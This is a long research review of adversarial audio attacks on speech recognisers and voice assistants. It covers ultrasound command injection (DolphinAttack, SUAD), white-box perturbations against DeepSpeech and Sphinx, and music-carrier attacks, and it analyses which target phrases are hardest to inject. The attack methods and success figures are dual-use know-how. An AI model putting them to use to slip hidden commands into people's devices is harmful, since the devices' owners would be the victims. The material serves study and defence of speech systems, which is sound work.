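The same study includes a white-box attack on CMU Sphinx, an open-source recogniser. This time the researchers built sounds directly from the recogniser's model of each phoneme rather than from a recording, and they made the phonemes much shorter than in normal speech. All three target commands began with "okay google". The first went on to ask for a photo ("take a picture"), the second for a text message to a number ("text 12345"), and the third for a visit to a website ("browse to evil.com").

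A list of Sphinx's transcripts of early versions shows which words it got wrong. For the first command, it missed or changed the "a" in 13 of 15 transcripts, often writing "take picture" or just "picture". For the second, it missed or changed "two" in 15 of 16. For the third, it missed or changed "to" in 9 of 17, not counting transcripts with "two", which sounds the same. It nearly always transcribed longer words such as "google" and "browse" correctly.

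In this test, Sphinx had no language model to fill in the missing "a". How much an error matters also depends on the command. A phone could probably still act on "take picture", but a text sent to 1345 goes to the wrong number. After the researchers used these results to lengthen phonemes where necessary, Sphinx recognised over 90% of the phrases. They then played "okay google, take a picture" over the air 100 times, and it succeeded 82 times. Only one of 377 human transcripts of the white-box commands had the right meaning.

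Much of the difference between words therefore disappeared once the attackers used more audio for the poorly recognized ones. A phrase can have a low success rate in one version of an attack simply because that version gives some of the words too little time.

### Ultrasound: 100%, 98% and 96%

For *DolphinAttack*, a group at Zhejiang University sent three commands to an Apple Watch as ultrasound from 20 cm away, with 55 dB of background noise. They tried each command ten times in each of five languages. "Hey Siri" worked in 100% of trials, "Turn on airplane mode" in 98% and "Call 1234567890" in 96%. The researchers attribute the higher rate for "Hey Siri" to its shorter length.

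The success rate falls as the phrases get longer, from two to four to eleven words in English. But each command was tried only 50 times, with zero, one and two failures respectively. If "Hey Siri" and the phone number were equally easy, two failures in 100 tries would both fall on the same command about half the time. The 95% Wilson intervals also overlap heavily: 92.9% to 100% for "Hey Siri", 89.5% to 99.6% for airplane mode and 86.5% to 98.9% for the phone number.

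More tries would have helped only a little because of a ceiling effect. When a test is so easy that every command scores near 100%, the scores can barely differ. Suppose one command has a recognition threshold of 5 dB and another has a threshold of 10 dB. At an SNR of 30 dB, a recogniser will get both right practically every time. At 7 dB, it will get the first right more than half the time and the second less than half the time. At a low enough SNR, it will get both wrong every time. A test can reveal the 5 dB gap only if its SNRs are close to the two thresholds.

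### Louder noise opens a gap

*DolphinAttack* retested two of the commands on the Apple Watch under harder conditions, with recorded background sounds playing at three levels.

| Simulated place | Background noise | "Hey Siri" | "Turn on airplane mode" | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 55–65 dB | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| Café | 65–75 dB | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
| Street | 75–85 dB | 90% | 30% | 60 points |

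The gap widens from zero to 60 percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the garbled "OK Google" and "turn on airplane mode". The study does not give the number of tries, but the round percentages suggest ten for each entry. With so few tries, the gap in the café could easily be chance. The gap on the street is probably real, because two equally easy commands would produce a difference as large as 9 out of 10 against 3 out of 10 only about once in 50 experiments.

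The researchers again point to length. A command fails if the recogniser gets any word wrong, so each extra word adds a chance of failure. But this predicts a smaller gap than the one they found. If every word were equally hard and failed independently, a 90% success rate for the two words of "Hey Siri" would mean 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, for the four words of "Turn on airplane mode". The measured rate was 30%. With only ten tries, however, the true rate for "Hey Siri" could have been as low as 60%, which would lower the prediction to 36%, so this experiment alone does not rule out length as the explanation.

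The same calculation applies to the garbled commands, where there were 40 trials. The 95% success rate for "OK Google" predicts 90% for a phrase twice as long, but the rate for "turn on airplane mode" was 45%. Even the lower end of the interval for "OK Google", 83.5%, predicts about 70%, which is above the upper end of the interval for "turn on airplane mode". Length may explain some of the difference but is unlikely to explain all of it. The wake phrase did best in both studies, so the more likely explanation is that detecting a wake phrase is easier than transcribing a command.

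### Weaker signals and greater distances

Weakening the attack, like adding noise, makes a test harder. *DolphinAttack* tested lower ultrasound volumes with only one command, "Call 1234567890", so this test cannot compare commands. It does show a large difference between devices. The Apple Watch recognised the whole command every time once the sound was above 106.2 dB, while a Galaxy S6 Edge needed 113.96 dB, about six times the power. An experimenter who tested two phrases on different devices could easily mistake a difference this large for an effect of the phrase.

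Moving the loudspeaker away also weakens the signal, and the group did compare two commands at different distances. On both devices, the wake phrase generally succeeded more often than "Call 1234567890" at the same distance. It still worked every time at 100 cm on the watch and at 25 cm on the Galaxy.

The wake phrase's advantage did not hold on every device. The group measured the greatest distance at which each attack worked on a range of phones, computers and speakers. The wake phrase worked from further away on eight devices, and the command did on six. An iPhone 4s recognised an eleven-word call command from 175 cm but woke from no more than 110 cm, so a longer phrase can work from further away than a shorter one. Two iPhone SEs with the same hardware gave opposite results. One accepted the command from slightly further away (30 cm against 25 cm) and the other the wake phrase (24 cm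 against 21 cm), so differences of a few centimetres are not worth interpreting.

A wake phrase can be harder to inject than other commands because some assistants also check who is speaking. The group set up Siri on an iPhone 4S with one synthetic voice and then tried 89 others. All 89 succeeded with "Call 1234567890", but only 35 (39%) woke Siri with "Hey Siri". Siri checks for its owner's voice only when it hears "Hey Siri", and once awake it accepts commands from anyone. The shorter phrase did much worse in this test because of that check, and the order might be reversed on a different assistant.

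### Numbers and web addresses

The content of a command matters as well as its length. *DolphinAttack* found "Call 1234567890" and "Open dolphinattack.com" harder to inject than "Turn on airplane mode" or "How's the weather today?", but gives no separate success rates for this comparison. The paper's explanation is that a phone must recognize every digit or letter of a number or web address, whereas the word "weather" may be enough to trigger a forecast. Recognition was scored by exact match, so the results probably understate how often a phone would have carried out commands that can work despite recognition errors.

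Ordinary speech shows a similar pattern. *Scenario-Based Programming of Voice-Controlled Medical Robotic Systems*, which tested spoken commands for a robot, reports that all simple commands were recognised 100% of the time, another ceiling effect. Rates were lower for commands containing numbers, and almost all the errors were confusions between "eight" and "eighty" or between "seventy" and "seventeen". The recogniser confused "eight" with "eighty" in "eight degrees" but not when a different unit followed. A similar-sounding alternative that also makes sense in the command, as "eighty degrees" does, would explain this difference. Word length would hardly explain it.

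### Inaudible commands in 2025

More recent attacks work from farther away and on newer phones, but tests of them have added little evidence about individual commands. *SUAD* (2025) describes an attack that sends ultrasound through a tabletop to a phone lying on it. In tests on six phones, including an iPhone 13 and a Galaxy S24, the median success rate was above 89.8% for wake phrases and above 82.8% for commands such as "turn on camera" and "play music". An older tabletop attack, SurfingAttack, also did worse on commands than on wake phrases, which the researchers attributed to the commands being longer.

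"Play music" has no more words than "Hey Siri", so separate results for each command would have helped test that explanation, but the researchers report only the two groups. They also measured how noise affects the attack by sending 100 commands to an iPhone 13 at each of several noise levels. Their attack's success rate fell from 100% to 82%, and SurfingAttack's fell from 100% to 75%. They again combined all the commands, so the results cannot show whether noise affected some commands more than others, as it did on the Apple Watch.

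*A Portable and Stealthy Inaudible Voice Attack Based on Acoustic Metamaterials* (Ning, He and colleagues, 2025) reports results for different kinds of command. The device mutes the victim's phone, sends the attack command, switches the phone's hotspot on and off to check that the attack worked, and then restores the volume. Each kind of command succeeded in 49 of 50 rounds, or 98%.

These identical scores are weak evidence that the commands are equally easy, because the device sends each one five times in a row. In the group's other tests, which nearly always used "Send a message to Jack", a single attempt succeeded about 76% of the time at 8.85 metres. If attempts are independent, at least one of five would succeed about 99.9% of the time (the paper gives 99.76%). A command with only a 50% chance per attempt would still get through 96.9% of the time, or in about 48 rounds out of 50, only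 one or two fewer than a command that never failed.

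## Length and sounds of the target phrase: attacks on DeepSpeech

Studies of attacks that hide a target phrase in a song or an unrelated sentence measure how much distortion the attack adds to the audio, unlike studies of garbled and ultrasonic commands. This distortion should increase with the length of the phrase. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a study of untargeted attacks, notes that a targeted attack has to produce a specific and often lengthy output. But the measured effect of length on a recogniser called DeepSpeech was small. Each extra character added about 0.1 dB of distortion, while the distortion varied by about 30 dB between individual attacks.

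DeepSpeech is an open-source recogniser whose design dates from 2014. It produces transcripts letter by letter, so the length and spelling of a target phrase might matter.

### From frames to letters

According to *Audio Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2018), DeepSpeech splits a recording into 50 frames per second. For each frame, a neural network assigns a probability to every letter from a to z, to the space, and to a "blank", which adds nothing to the text. A spoken letter usually lasts several frames, so the network's output is much longer than the transcript. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC) matches this output to the transcript, so developers can train a recogniser on recordings and transcripts without marking where in the recording each letter occurs.

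An alignment assigns one symbol to each frame. CTC turns an alignment into text by merging neighbouring repeats and then deleting the blanks. If "–" stands for the blank, "o o n" and "o – n" both become "on". A blank between two identical letters keeps them from merging, so "google" needs one between its two o's.

Suppose a recording has only three frames, and the network gives these probabilities:

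| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| n | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| blank | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Five alignments become "on". The probability of each is the product of the probabilities of its symbols:

| Alignment | Probability |
|---|---|
| o o n | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.147 |
| o n n | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.147 |
| o – n | 0.7 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.196 |
| o n – | 0.7 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.042 |
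| – o n | 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.042 |

The probability of "on" is their sum, 0.574. The single letters "o" and "n" come to 0.145 each, so the recogniser outputs "on". In general,

p(y | X) = Σ p₁(π₁) × p₂(π₂) × … × p_T(π_T)

where the sum runs over all alignments π that become the text y, T is the number of frames, and pₜ(πₜ) is the probability of the alignment's symbol in frame t. The CTC loss is the negative logarithm of this probability. It is about 0.56 for "on" in the example, and it would be 0 if the network were certain.

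The factors in DeepSpeech's formula, unlike those in Whisper's, do not depend on the letters that came before. Unless a separate language model helps, the audio has to supply evidence for every letter of "mode", even after "turn on airplane". Phrase length may therefore matter more for DeepSpeech than for the audio language models that researchers attacked in 2025 and 2026.

CTC requires at least one frame for every character, so DeepSpeech cannot output more than 50 characters per second. "Turn on airplane mode" has 21 characters, counting spaces, and needs at least 0.42 seconds of audio. "OK Google" has nine characters and a compulsory blank between the two o's, so it needs at least 0.2 seconds.

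### Why length and spelling should affect the cost

Carlini and Wagner had white-box access to DeepSpeech. In its basic form, their attack looks for a perturbation δ that makes this sum as small as possible:

‖δ‖² + c × CTC loss(x + δ, y)

Here x is the carrier and y is the target phrase. The first term is small when the perturbation is quiet, and the second is small when the recogniser is close to outputting the target. c is the weight on the second term.

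Each extra character in the target needs at least one frame that would otherwise have gone to another symbol, so a longer target usually means changing more of the recording. Letters that the recogniser already transcribes in the right place need little or no change, as when an attack turns "lock" into CLOCK.

Carlini and Wagner found that some characters are harder to make the recogniser output than others, so the spelling of the target phrase matters. With a single c for the whole phrase, c has to be large enough for the hardest character, which makes the perturbation louder than the easier characters need. The CTC loss also causes unnecessary changes. If the target is "ABCD" and the recogniser already outputs "ABCX", only the last letter needs to change, but minimising the loss also makes the "A" sound even more like an "A".

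### A tenth of a decibel per character

To test the attack, Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's collection of volunteers' speech, and picked ten wrong transcripts at random as targets for each. They fed the files directly into the recogniser and counted only exact matches as successes. All of the attacks succeeded, but the audio did not work when played over the air. An earlier attack, Houdini, had worked only for targets that sounded similar to the original speech.

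A success rate of 100% is another ceiling effect, so harder targets have to be identified by a different measure, such as the size of the perturbation. Carlini and Wagner compared the peak of the perturbation with the peak of the carrier and got a mean of −31 dB, so the carrier's peak was about 35 times higher. This corresponds roughly to an SNR of 31 dB, although SNR compares average power instead of peaks. For 95% of the attacks, the peak ratio was between −15 and −45 dB.

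Each extra character in the target added about 0.1 dB to the perturbation. "Turn on airplane mode" is 12 characters longer than "OK Google", so its perturbation should be about 1.2 dB louder, with a peak about 15% higher. The range from −15 to −45 dB is 25 times as wide, a 32-fold difference in peak height. Knowing that one target is 12 characters longer therefore barely helps predict which of two attacks will need the louder perturbation.

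Length could still matter on average. The 30 dB range describes individual pairs of carrier and target, and Carlini and Wagner do not separate the part due to the carrier from the part due to the target. Averaged over many carriers, a difference of 1.2 dB between two phrases might be clear. It would still be small compared with the effects of other changes in the same study:

| Change | Effect on the perturbation |
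|---|---|
| Target 12 characters longer | about 1.2 dB louder (predicted) |
| Improved loss function | 7 dB quieter |
| Attack has to survive added random noise | about 10 dB louder |
| Classical music as carrier instead of speech | 11 dB louder |
| Target with a character in every frame | 13 dB louder |
| Attack has to survive MP3 compression | about 15 dB louder |

The improved loss function gave each part of the target its own weight and stopped optimizing letters that were already right. This lowered the mean distortion from −31 to −38 dB, as much as shortening the target by 70 characters would at 0.1 dB per character. Hard characters probably account for some of that reduction, but the researchers made both changes together and do not list the hard characters. The quieter attacks were reliable only against a greedy decoder, which takes the most probable symbol in each frame. A beam-search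 decoder, which compares many alignments, often produced a near match rather than the exact target.

The length of the carrier had the opposite effect. Carlini and Wagner found longer speech easier to redirect, which they attribute to how little distortion it takes to silence sounds. A perturbation below −45 dB was enough to make DeepSpeech output nothing. A long sentence contains many sounds, so the attacker can silence the unwanted ones and keep a sequence that nearly matches the target. With a short sentence, the perturbation has to supply more of the letters. The effects of carrier length and target length seemed to roughly cancel out, but Carlini and Wagner could not establish this statistically.

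### Crowded carriers

The figure of 0.1 dB per character is an average over ordinary targets. Carlini and Wagner also tried targets at the limit of 50 characters per second, which needed a mean distortion of −18 dB. English speech runs at roughly 15 characters per second, so filling every frame of a four-second clip adds about 140 characters. At 0.1 dB each, those characters would add 14 dB of distortion, close to the 13 dB increase Carlini and Wagner found. The agreement is only rough because the dense attacks used a different loss function.

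Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021) tested crowding more systematically in *Dompteur*. They attacked a recogniser built with Kaldi, an open-source toolkit. The recogniser finds the likely speech sounds in each frame and then searches for the most probable words, without using CTC. They varied the number of target speech sounds per second of carrier from 1 to 20 and ran 20 attacks at each rate, 400 in all. The SNR generally fell as the rate rose to about 12 sounds per second, then levelled off. They had expected the fall because an attacker hiding more sounds must change the signal more.

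The result of this test depends on the target's length relative to the carrier's. In a five-second clip, "OK Google" has eight phonemes, or 1.6 per second, and "turn on airplane mode" has fourteen, or 2.8 per second. Both rates are near the easy end of the range. In a clip of just over one second, "turn on airplane mode" would reach 12 per second. An experimenter who uses only long clips will therefore probably underestimate how much harder a longer command is to embed in a short clip.

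Eisenhofer and colleagues used a single target, "send secret financial report", in their main experiments. They chose an easy target so that the choice would not affect their comparison of defences. That makes sense for testing a defence, but the main results can't be used to compare targets.

### Three lengths and two languages

Two studies from 2022 tested the effect of the target phrase more directly, both on DeepSpeech 0.4.1. *FAAG* (Miao, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a study of faster attacks, tried three target phrases of different lengths on the same 100 recordings. The table gives its results when the perturbation could cover the whole recording.

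| Target | Characters | Characters correct, on average | Wrong characters per attempt (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "call john" | 9 | 84.4% | 1.4 |
| "call john smith" | 15 | 89.1% | 1.6 |
| "call john smith and david" | 25 | 95.5% | 1.1 |

The longest target seems to do best, but the paper's introduction reports a slight advantage for targets with fewer words. The scoring method explains much of the pattern. Miao and colleagues define the success rate as one minus the character error rate, so it measures how much of the phrase was right rather than how often the attack worked. One wrong letter lowers the score by 11 percentage points for "call john" and by only 4 for the longest phrase. The number of wrong letters per attempt was similar for all three phrases. Scoring by exact match could have produced a different order, but the researchers do not report it. They also allowed the attack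 only a fifth as many steps as Carlini and Wagner did, which may be why it fell short of 100%.

The reported distortions were 27, 29 and 32 dB, from the shortest target to the longest, but it is unclear whether they mean that longer phrases need louder or quieter perturbations. Miao and colleagues treat a larger number as a louder perturbation, in which case each extra character would add about 0.3 dB. But Carlini and Wagner's figures for the same kind of attack are negative, and a larger number after the minus sign means a quieter perturbation. If Miao and colleagues left out the minus sign, the longest phrase needed the quietest perturbation.

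A second comparison kept the length at 15 characters and changed the words. "Call john smith", "call david jone" and "play music list" scored between 89.1% and 90.4%, with distortions of 26 to 29 dB. The researchers concluded that the choice of words had no noticeable effect. That is a fair conclusion for these three phrases, but all are short commands made of common words and sounds, and two start with "call". The researchers also tried more than a hundred ordinary voice commands but reported only the average.

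The position of the phrase in the recording mattered far more. When Miao and colleagues confined the perturbation for "call john smith" to the beginning of one recording, the attack worked about as well as one on the whole recording, or better. At the end, the success rate stayed below 25%, and the recogniser usually missed the word "call". In the middle, the attack did not work. They suggest that the speech before the phrase influences how the recogniser transcribes it.

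*Language Dependencies in Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (Markert, Mirdita and Böttinger, 2022) repeated Carlini and Wagner's attack on an English and a German version of DeepSpeech, with 40 attacks per language for each kind of change to the original sentence. In both languages, every attack succeeded when the target was about as long as the original, half as long, or the same sentence with one negating word inserted. When the target was meant to be 50% longer, 39 of 40 attacks succeeded in each language. One failure against none is too small a difference to show that longer targets fail more often.

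In both failures, the target was much longer than the original phrase. In English, the attack could not turn "Poor Alice" into "Alexa open the door and shut down alarm". That target has 39 characters against 10, which makes it nearly four times as long, not 50% longer. The German target that failed was almost three times as long as its original. Markert and colleagues suggest that an attack is more likely to fail when the target has many letters and sounds that the carrier lacks, which fits Carlini and Wagner's explanation of why short carriers are harder. CTC's limit on characters per second may also have contributed, because the English target needs at least 0.8 seconds of audio and a recording of two words may barely last that long.

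The German recogniser was generally easier to attack. The attack first succeeded sooner on it in all four of these experiments and needed a significantly quieter perturbation in three. Markert and colleagues suggest that this may be because German spelling follows pronunciation more closely. However, the German recogniser was also weaker, which could make it easier to fool in any language. It had 162 hours of training speech and a word error rate of 15.1%, while the researchers give 1,000 hours and 8.26% for the English one. Miao and colleagues list additional training data for the same English version, so the real gap in training data was probably larger. With a second attack, which also tries to hide the perturbation from human ears, neither language was consistently easier to attack.

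Markert and colleagues also changed one sound at a time, as in "can" to "con" in English or "Frau" (woman) to "frei" (free) in German. This time English seemed easier to attack, but they made only seven examples for each of three types of sound in each language and did no statistical test. "Can" to "con" is the same kind of vowel change as Alexa's "luck" to "lock", but they do not rank the individual sounds, so we cannot tell whether the swaps a recogniser makes by accident are also the easiest to force.

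### Sixteen targets, from "yes" to long pangrams

Dar, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested the widest range of targets in *Impact of Phonetics on Speaker Identity in Adversarial Voice Attack*. They used Carlini and Wagner's method on DeepSpeech with 16 targets, ranging from "yes" and "open the door" to tongue-twisters and pangrams (sentences that contain every letter of the alphabet). The carriers were 109 recordings, each of a different native English speaker.

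The main question was how far the attack changes the speaker's apparent identity. Speaker-verification software reduces a recording to a list of numbers that describes the voice, and accepts two recordings as the same person if their lists are similar enough. Dar and colleagues set the threshold so that the software wrongly accepted 0.1% of pairs from different people. The match rate is the share of attacked recordings that still passed as the original speaker. The table shows this rate for two verification models, ECAPA and ResNet, and combines results from the paper and its companion page, *ICASSP 2025* (2025). The character counts include spaces.

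| Target | Characters | Speakers | Match rate, ECAPA | Match rate, ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "yes" | 3 | 109 | 100% | 100% |
| "open the door" | 13 | 109 | 100% | 100% |
| "call emergency services" | 23 | 109 | 97.2% | 98.2% |
| "shhh she sees the sea fish" | 26 | 109 | 99.1% | 100% |
| "i whisper while walking wildly" | 30 | 109 | 100% | 100% |
| "glib jocks quiz nymph to vex dwarf" | 34 | 95 | 84.2% | 95.8% |
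| "the quick brown fox jumped over the lazy dog" | 44 | 109 | 90.8% | 98.2% |
| "just before twilight the wizard…" | 108 | 81 | 44.4% | 71.6% |
| "quantum driven flux engines…" | 123 | 47 | 68.1% | 74.5% |

A low match rate is only indirect evidence that a target is hard to inject. A louder perturbation tends to change the voice more, so targets that need louder perturbations should have lower match rates, but a quiet perturbation could also disturb the features that the software relies on. Dar and colleagues found lower match rates at lower SNRs. At about 40 dB, people could not hear the perturbation, but match rates for complex targets had already dropped. They dropped further at about 30 dB, and at about 15 dB ECAPA's match rate was below 53% for two of the long pangrams.

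If 40 dB is typical of the short commands and 15 dB of those pangrams, the difference is 25 dB. At Carlini and Wagner's 0.1 dB per character, the difference in length would account for only about 11 dB. Crowding in short recordings, difficult sounds, or the different ways of measuring the perturbation could explain the rest.

The number of speakers also falls for longer targets, from 109 for the short commands to 95, 81 and 47, and the paper does not explain why. The missing attacks may have failed, which would mean that long targets are harder to inject and that their match rates come from the speakers for whom the attack was easiest. Some recordings may also have been too short to hold the text, since the longest target, at 134 characters, needs about 2.7 seconds. Neither explanation accounts for all the counts, because the 44-character pangram has all 109 speakers, while three targets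 of 34, 39 and 68 characters each have 95. The researchers may have run those three with fewer speakers, so the counts are not a reliable measure of failure.

Dar and colleagues conclude that the sounds of a target matter as well as its length. They say that fricatives, affricates (such as the "j" in "jocks") and stops make the speaker's identity less stable, and that vowel-rich phrases preserve it better. Their figures give this only limited support. "Shhh she sees the sea fish", which is full of fricatives, had match rates of 99.1% and 100%. "Do go big bag dig" and "two tall teachers talk to tim", which they chose for their stops, both reached 100%. Among the long targets, "quantum driven flux engines…", which they describe as dense with fricatives and affricates, did better than the 108-character pangram.

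Length does not fully explain the match rates either. "I whisper while walking wildly" and "glib jocks quiz nymph to vex dwarf" differ by only four characters, but ECAPA's match rate was 100% for the first and 84.2% for the second. The second phrase is a pangram, so it includes letters such as q, x and z, which are rare in English and therefore in DeepSpeech's training data. These letters may be hard to force, but this is only a guess, because there is just one phrase of each kind and the speakers may have differed. All the targets above 60 characters also have rare letters or dense consonants, so any of the three could explain their low match rates.

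## Three phrases in the same music: how carrier and target interact

Carlini and Wagner paired many carriers with many targets on DeepSpeech, but did not separate the effect of the carrier from that of the target. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, tried three target phrases in each of two music clips on the same recogniser. "Ok google" was the hardest phrase to inject into either clip, although it is the shortest. Which of the other two was easier to inject depended on the carrier.

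### Two clips, three phrases

Both clips lasted four seconds. One came from Bach's Cello Suite No. 1, which has no singing, and the other from a song by the pop act Owl City. The target phrases were "hello world", "open the door" and "ok google".

The attack had to work over the air, so Yakura and Sakuma simulated loudspeaker playback and microphone recording while they built the perturbation. At each step, their program added echoes measured in real rooms and some random noise, then adjusted the perturbation to bring DeepSpeech's output closer to the target. The perturbation generally grew louder with successive steps. The researchers generated 500 intermediate versions for each pair of clip and phrase, and tested the audio by playing it ten times through a loudspeaker and ten times over FM radio. The table gives the SNR at which every play produced exactly the target phrase. A higher value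 means a quieter perturbation.

| Carrier | "hello world" | "open the door" | "ok google" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bach | 9.3 dB | 5.3 dB | 0.2 dB |
| Owl City | 11.8 dB | 13.4 dB | 2.6 dB |
| Difference | 2.5 dB | 8.1 dB | 2.4 dB |

The phrase "ok google" needed a perturbation about 8 times as powerful as "hello world" did in the Bach clip, and about 12 times as powerful as "open the door" did in the Owl City clip. At 0.2 dB, the perturbation is almost as powerful as the music.

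All six pairs needed much less perturbation when Yakura and Sakuma lowered the required success rate from 100% to at least 50% by both loudspeaker and radio. For "ok google" in the Owl City clip, the SNR rose from 2.6 to 8.7 dB, which cuts the perturbation's power to about a quarter. That version worked in 90% of plays through the loudspeaker and 70% by radio. "Ok google" still needed the strongest perturbation of the three phrases in that clip, because the other two worked every time at 11.8 and 13.4 dB.

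A louder perturbation did not clearly make the attack more noticeable. The researchers played each of the six 100% versions to 25 people, and nobody heard a target phrase in any of them. In the Bach clip, 9 people noticed something abnormal when the target was "hello world", 14 when it was "open the door" and 12 when it was "ok google", which had by far the loudest perturbation. With so few listeners, these differences could easily be due to chance.

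### Length does not explain the order

"Ok google" has 9 characters, "hello world" has 11 and "open the door" has 13. By Carlini and Wagner's figure of 0.1 dB per character, "open the door" should need a perturbation about 0.4 dB louder than "ok google" does. Instead, its perturbation was 5.1 dB quieter in the Bach clip and 10.8 dB quieter in the Owl City clip. The compulsory blank between double letters doesn't explain the order of the three phrases either, since each has exactly one double letter.

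The swap between the other two phrases is harder to predict. "Hello world" was cheaper than "open the door" by 4.0 dB in the Bach clip and dearer by 1.6 dB in the Owl City clip. If carrier and target affected the cost independently, changing the clip would help every phrase by the same number of decibels. Any departure from this is called an interaction:

SNR = overall average + carrier effect + target effect + interaction

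The six values average 7.1 dB. The Bach clip averages 2.2 dB below that, and "open the door" averages 2.3 dB above it. Without an interaction, "open the door" in the Bach clip should work at about 7.2 dB. The measured value was 5.3 dB, so the interaction is −1.9 dB. In the Owl City clip, the interaction for the same phrase is +1.9 dB. For the other two phrases, the interaction is about 1 dB in size.

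The choice of phrase mattered more than the interaction between phrase and clip. Averaged over the two clips, the phrases differ by up to 9.2 dB, while the clips differ by 4.3 dB. The interaction is large enough to reverse the order of "open the door" and "hello world", which are similar in difficulty, but not to make "ok google" easy to inject. Someone who tested only the Bach clip would conclude that "open the door" is harder to inject than "hello world". An attacker who can choose the music would pick the Owl City clip, where "open the door" is the easiest of the three phrases.

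### Sung phonemes and other explanations

Yakura and Sakuma suggest that phonemes in the singing help to build the target phrase, an idea they take from an earlier study of attacks hidden in songs. A cello supplies none. (One sentence in the paper gives the Bach attacks the larger SNR. This contradicts the paper's own tables, and the explanation that follows it makes sense only if the Owl City attacks had the larger SNR.)

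This explanation could also account for the interaction. A few seconds of singing contain only some of the phonemes of English. If the clip has vowels like those in "open" and "door" in a useful order, "open the door" should benefit more than the other phrases. But the researchers do not compare the phonemes in the lyrics with those in the targets, so this is untested.

Loudness could be a simpler explanation for part of the difference between the clips, because a perturbation of the same power gives a higher SNR in a louder clip. That would raise the SNR of all three phrases by the same amount. It might explain the gain of about 2.5 dB for "hello world" and "ok google", but not the additional 5.6 dB for "open the door".

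### Was "google" too rare?

In an earlier version of the study, which used only the Bach clip, the attack on "ok google" failed completely. After 10,000 steps, DeepSpeech's output was still "oh good" or "oh god". Yakura and Sakuma blamed DeepSpeech's language model. They counted 23 occurrences of "google" and 2,367 of "good" in Mozilla's Common Voice collection, which they took to be the training data.

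The mechanism is plausible. According to Mozilla's 2017 blog post *A Journey to &lt;10% Word Error Rate*, DeepSpeech's decoder uses a language model each time it evaluates a possible addition to the transcript. The CTC loss that guides these attacks does not include the language model. The audio may therefore have to favour an unlikely word by a wide margin to keep the decoder from replacing it with a more likely one.

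The word counts may come from the wrong data, which weakens them as evidence. In Mozilla's forum thread *Using Deep Speech*, a developer says the released recogniser was trained on LibriSpeech, Fisher and Switchboard, which are collections of audiobook readings and telephone calls. Mozilla's release notes for version 0.1.1 list the same three. Mozilla added an early copy of Common Voice in version 0.2.0. Yakura and Sakuma do not name the version they attacked, so the counts may not apply to it.

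The counts also cover only "google", one of the two words that went wrong. DeepSpeech also wrote "oh" for "ok", which is a common word in speech. Spelling may have contributed, since many transcripts have "okay" and only "ok" counted as a success. The claim that "google" was hard to produce because it was rare is therefore a conjecture. Repeating the attack with the language model switched off would test it. If "ok google" then became about as easy to produce as the other phrases, the language model would be the likely cause of the difficulty.

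### How firm the six numbers are

The earlier version also shows how much the measured difficulty of injecting a phrase depends on the attack algorithm. In that version, "open the door" in the Bach clip needed an SNR of −2.7 dB, which means the perturbation had nearly twice the power of the music. In the final version it needed 5.3 dB, while "hello world" stayed at 9.3 dB, so the gap between the two phrases shrank from 12 dB to 4 dB with the same carrier, targets and type of recogniser. "Ok google" went from complete failure to complete success. Further improvements to the algorithm might shrink the remaining gaps too.

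Ten plays is also a small sample. If all ten succeed, the 95% Wilson interval for the true success rate runs from 72% to 100%. Choosing the quietest version that passes tends to favour versions that passed by luck. An error of a decibel or two from this would matter little for "ok google", but it could erase the 1.6 dB gap between the other two phrases in the Owl City clip. The evidence for the swap is therefore weaker than the evidence that "ok google" needs the loudest perturbation.

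The experiment used only three phrases, two clips and one recogniser that is long out of date, so it can show that the order of phrases may depend on the carrier, but not how often this happens.

### Every keyword turned into every other

Tests with single keywords cover far more combinations. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) attacked a small recogniser that assigns one-second clips to a fixed list of words such as "yes", "no", "left" and "stop". They took 50 recordings of each of ten words and tried to turn every recording into each of the other nine words, making 4,500 attempts across 90 source-target pairs. The attack was black-box, but the researchers could see the recogniser's score for every word. It succeeded in 87% of attempts.

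Yakura and Sakuma fixed the success rate and compared the loudness. Alzantot and colleagues instead fixed a limit on the noise and measured how often the attack worked. They confined the noise to the lowest 8 of the 16 bits in each audio sample, which keeps its peak about 42 dB below the loudest sound the file can hold. Because the limit is the same for every file, a quiet recording receives more noise relative to the speech. Some source words could therefore look easy to attack only because people said them quietly.

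The results form a matrix with a row for each source word and a column for each target. If a target is hard to reach from every source word, its column will have low values. If source and target interact, some pairs will succeed much more or less often than their row and column suggest. Alzantot and colleagues plot the whole matrix but discuss only the average. The rates for single pairs are also imprecise, because each comes from only 50 attempts. Even if all 90 pairs were equally hard, chance would spread most of their success rates between about 77% and 96%.

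Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2020), in *Extending Adversarial Attacks to Produce Adversarial Class Probability Distributions*, define a similar matrix for spoken commands. Each entry is

r(i, j) = (recordings of command i that the attack can turn into command j) / (all recordings of command i)

and only attacks within a set distortion limit count. For a given recording, some commands may be out of reach. The researchers wanted to control how often each command appears in the output, so that a defender would not notice an unusual mix. One of their methods never asks for a change from i to j more often than r(i, j) allows. With low distortion limits, this restriction often made the desired mix impossible.

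They began by running four standard attack algorithms on 1,000 recordings of each command, letting each algorithm produce whatever wrong command it could. The mix of outputs changed considerably, with some commands coming up more often than before and others less. Different algorithms could also produce similar mixes. This suggests that certain commands are easy targets because of how the recogniser divides up the possible sounds, not because of a quirk in one algorithm.

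These recognisers have to choose from a short list, while a full speech recogniser can also output other words or nothing. In *PhantomSound*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) mixed recordings of "stop" and "backward", and Google's speech-to-text service returned no transcript for the result. An attack on such a service may have to get past a wide range of sounds that produce no output, so a matrix for ten keywords is probably a poor guide to how hard it is to target whole phrases.

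### The victim's voice as the carrier

Guo and colleagues used the victim's live speech as the carrier. Their attack plays a short perturbation while the victim is talking, so that the recogniser transcribes "turn right", for example, as "turn left". The attacker therefore can't choose the carrier freely.

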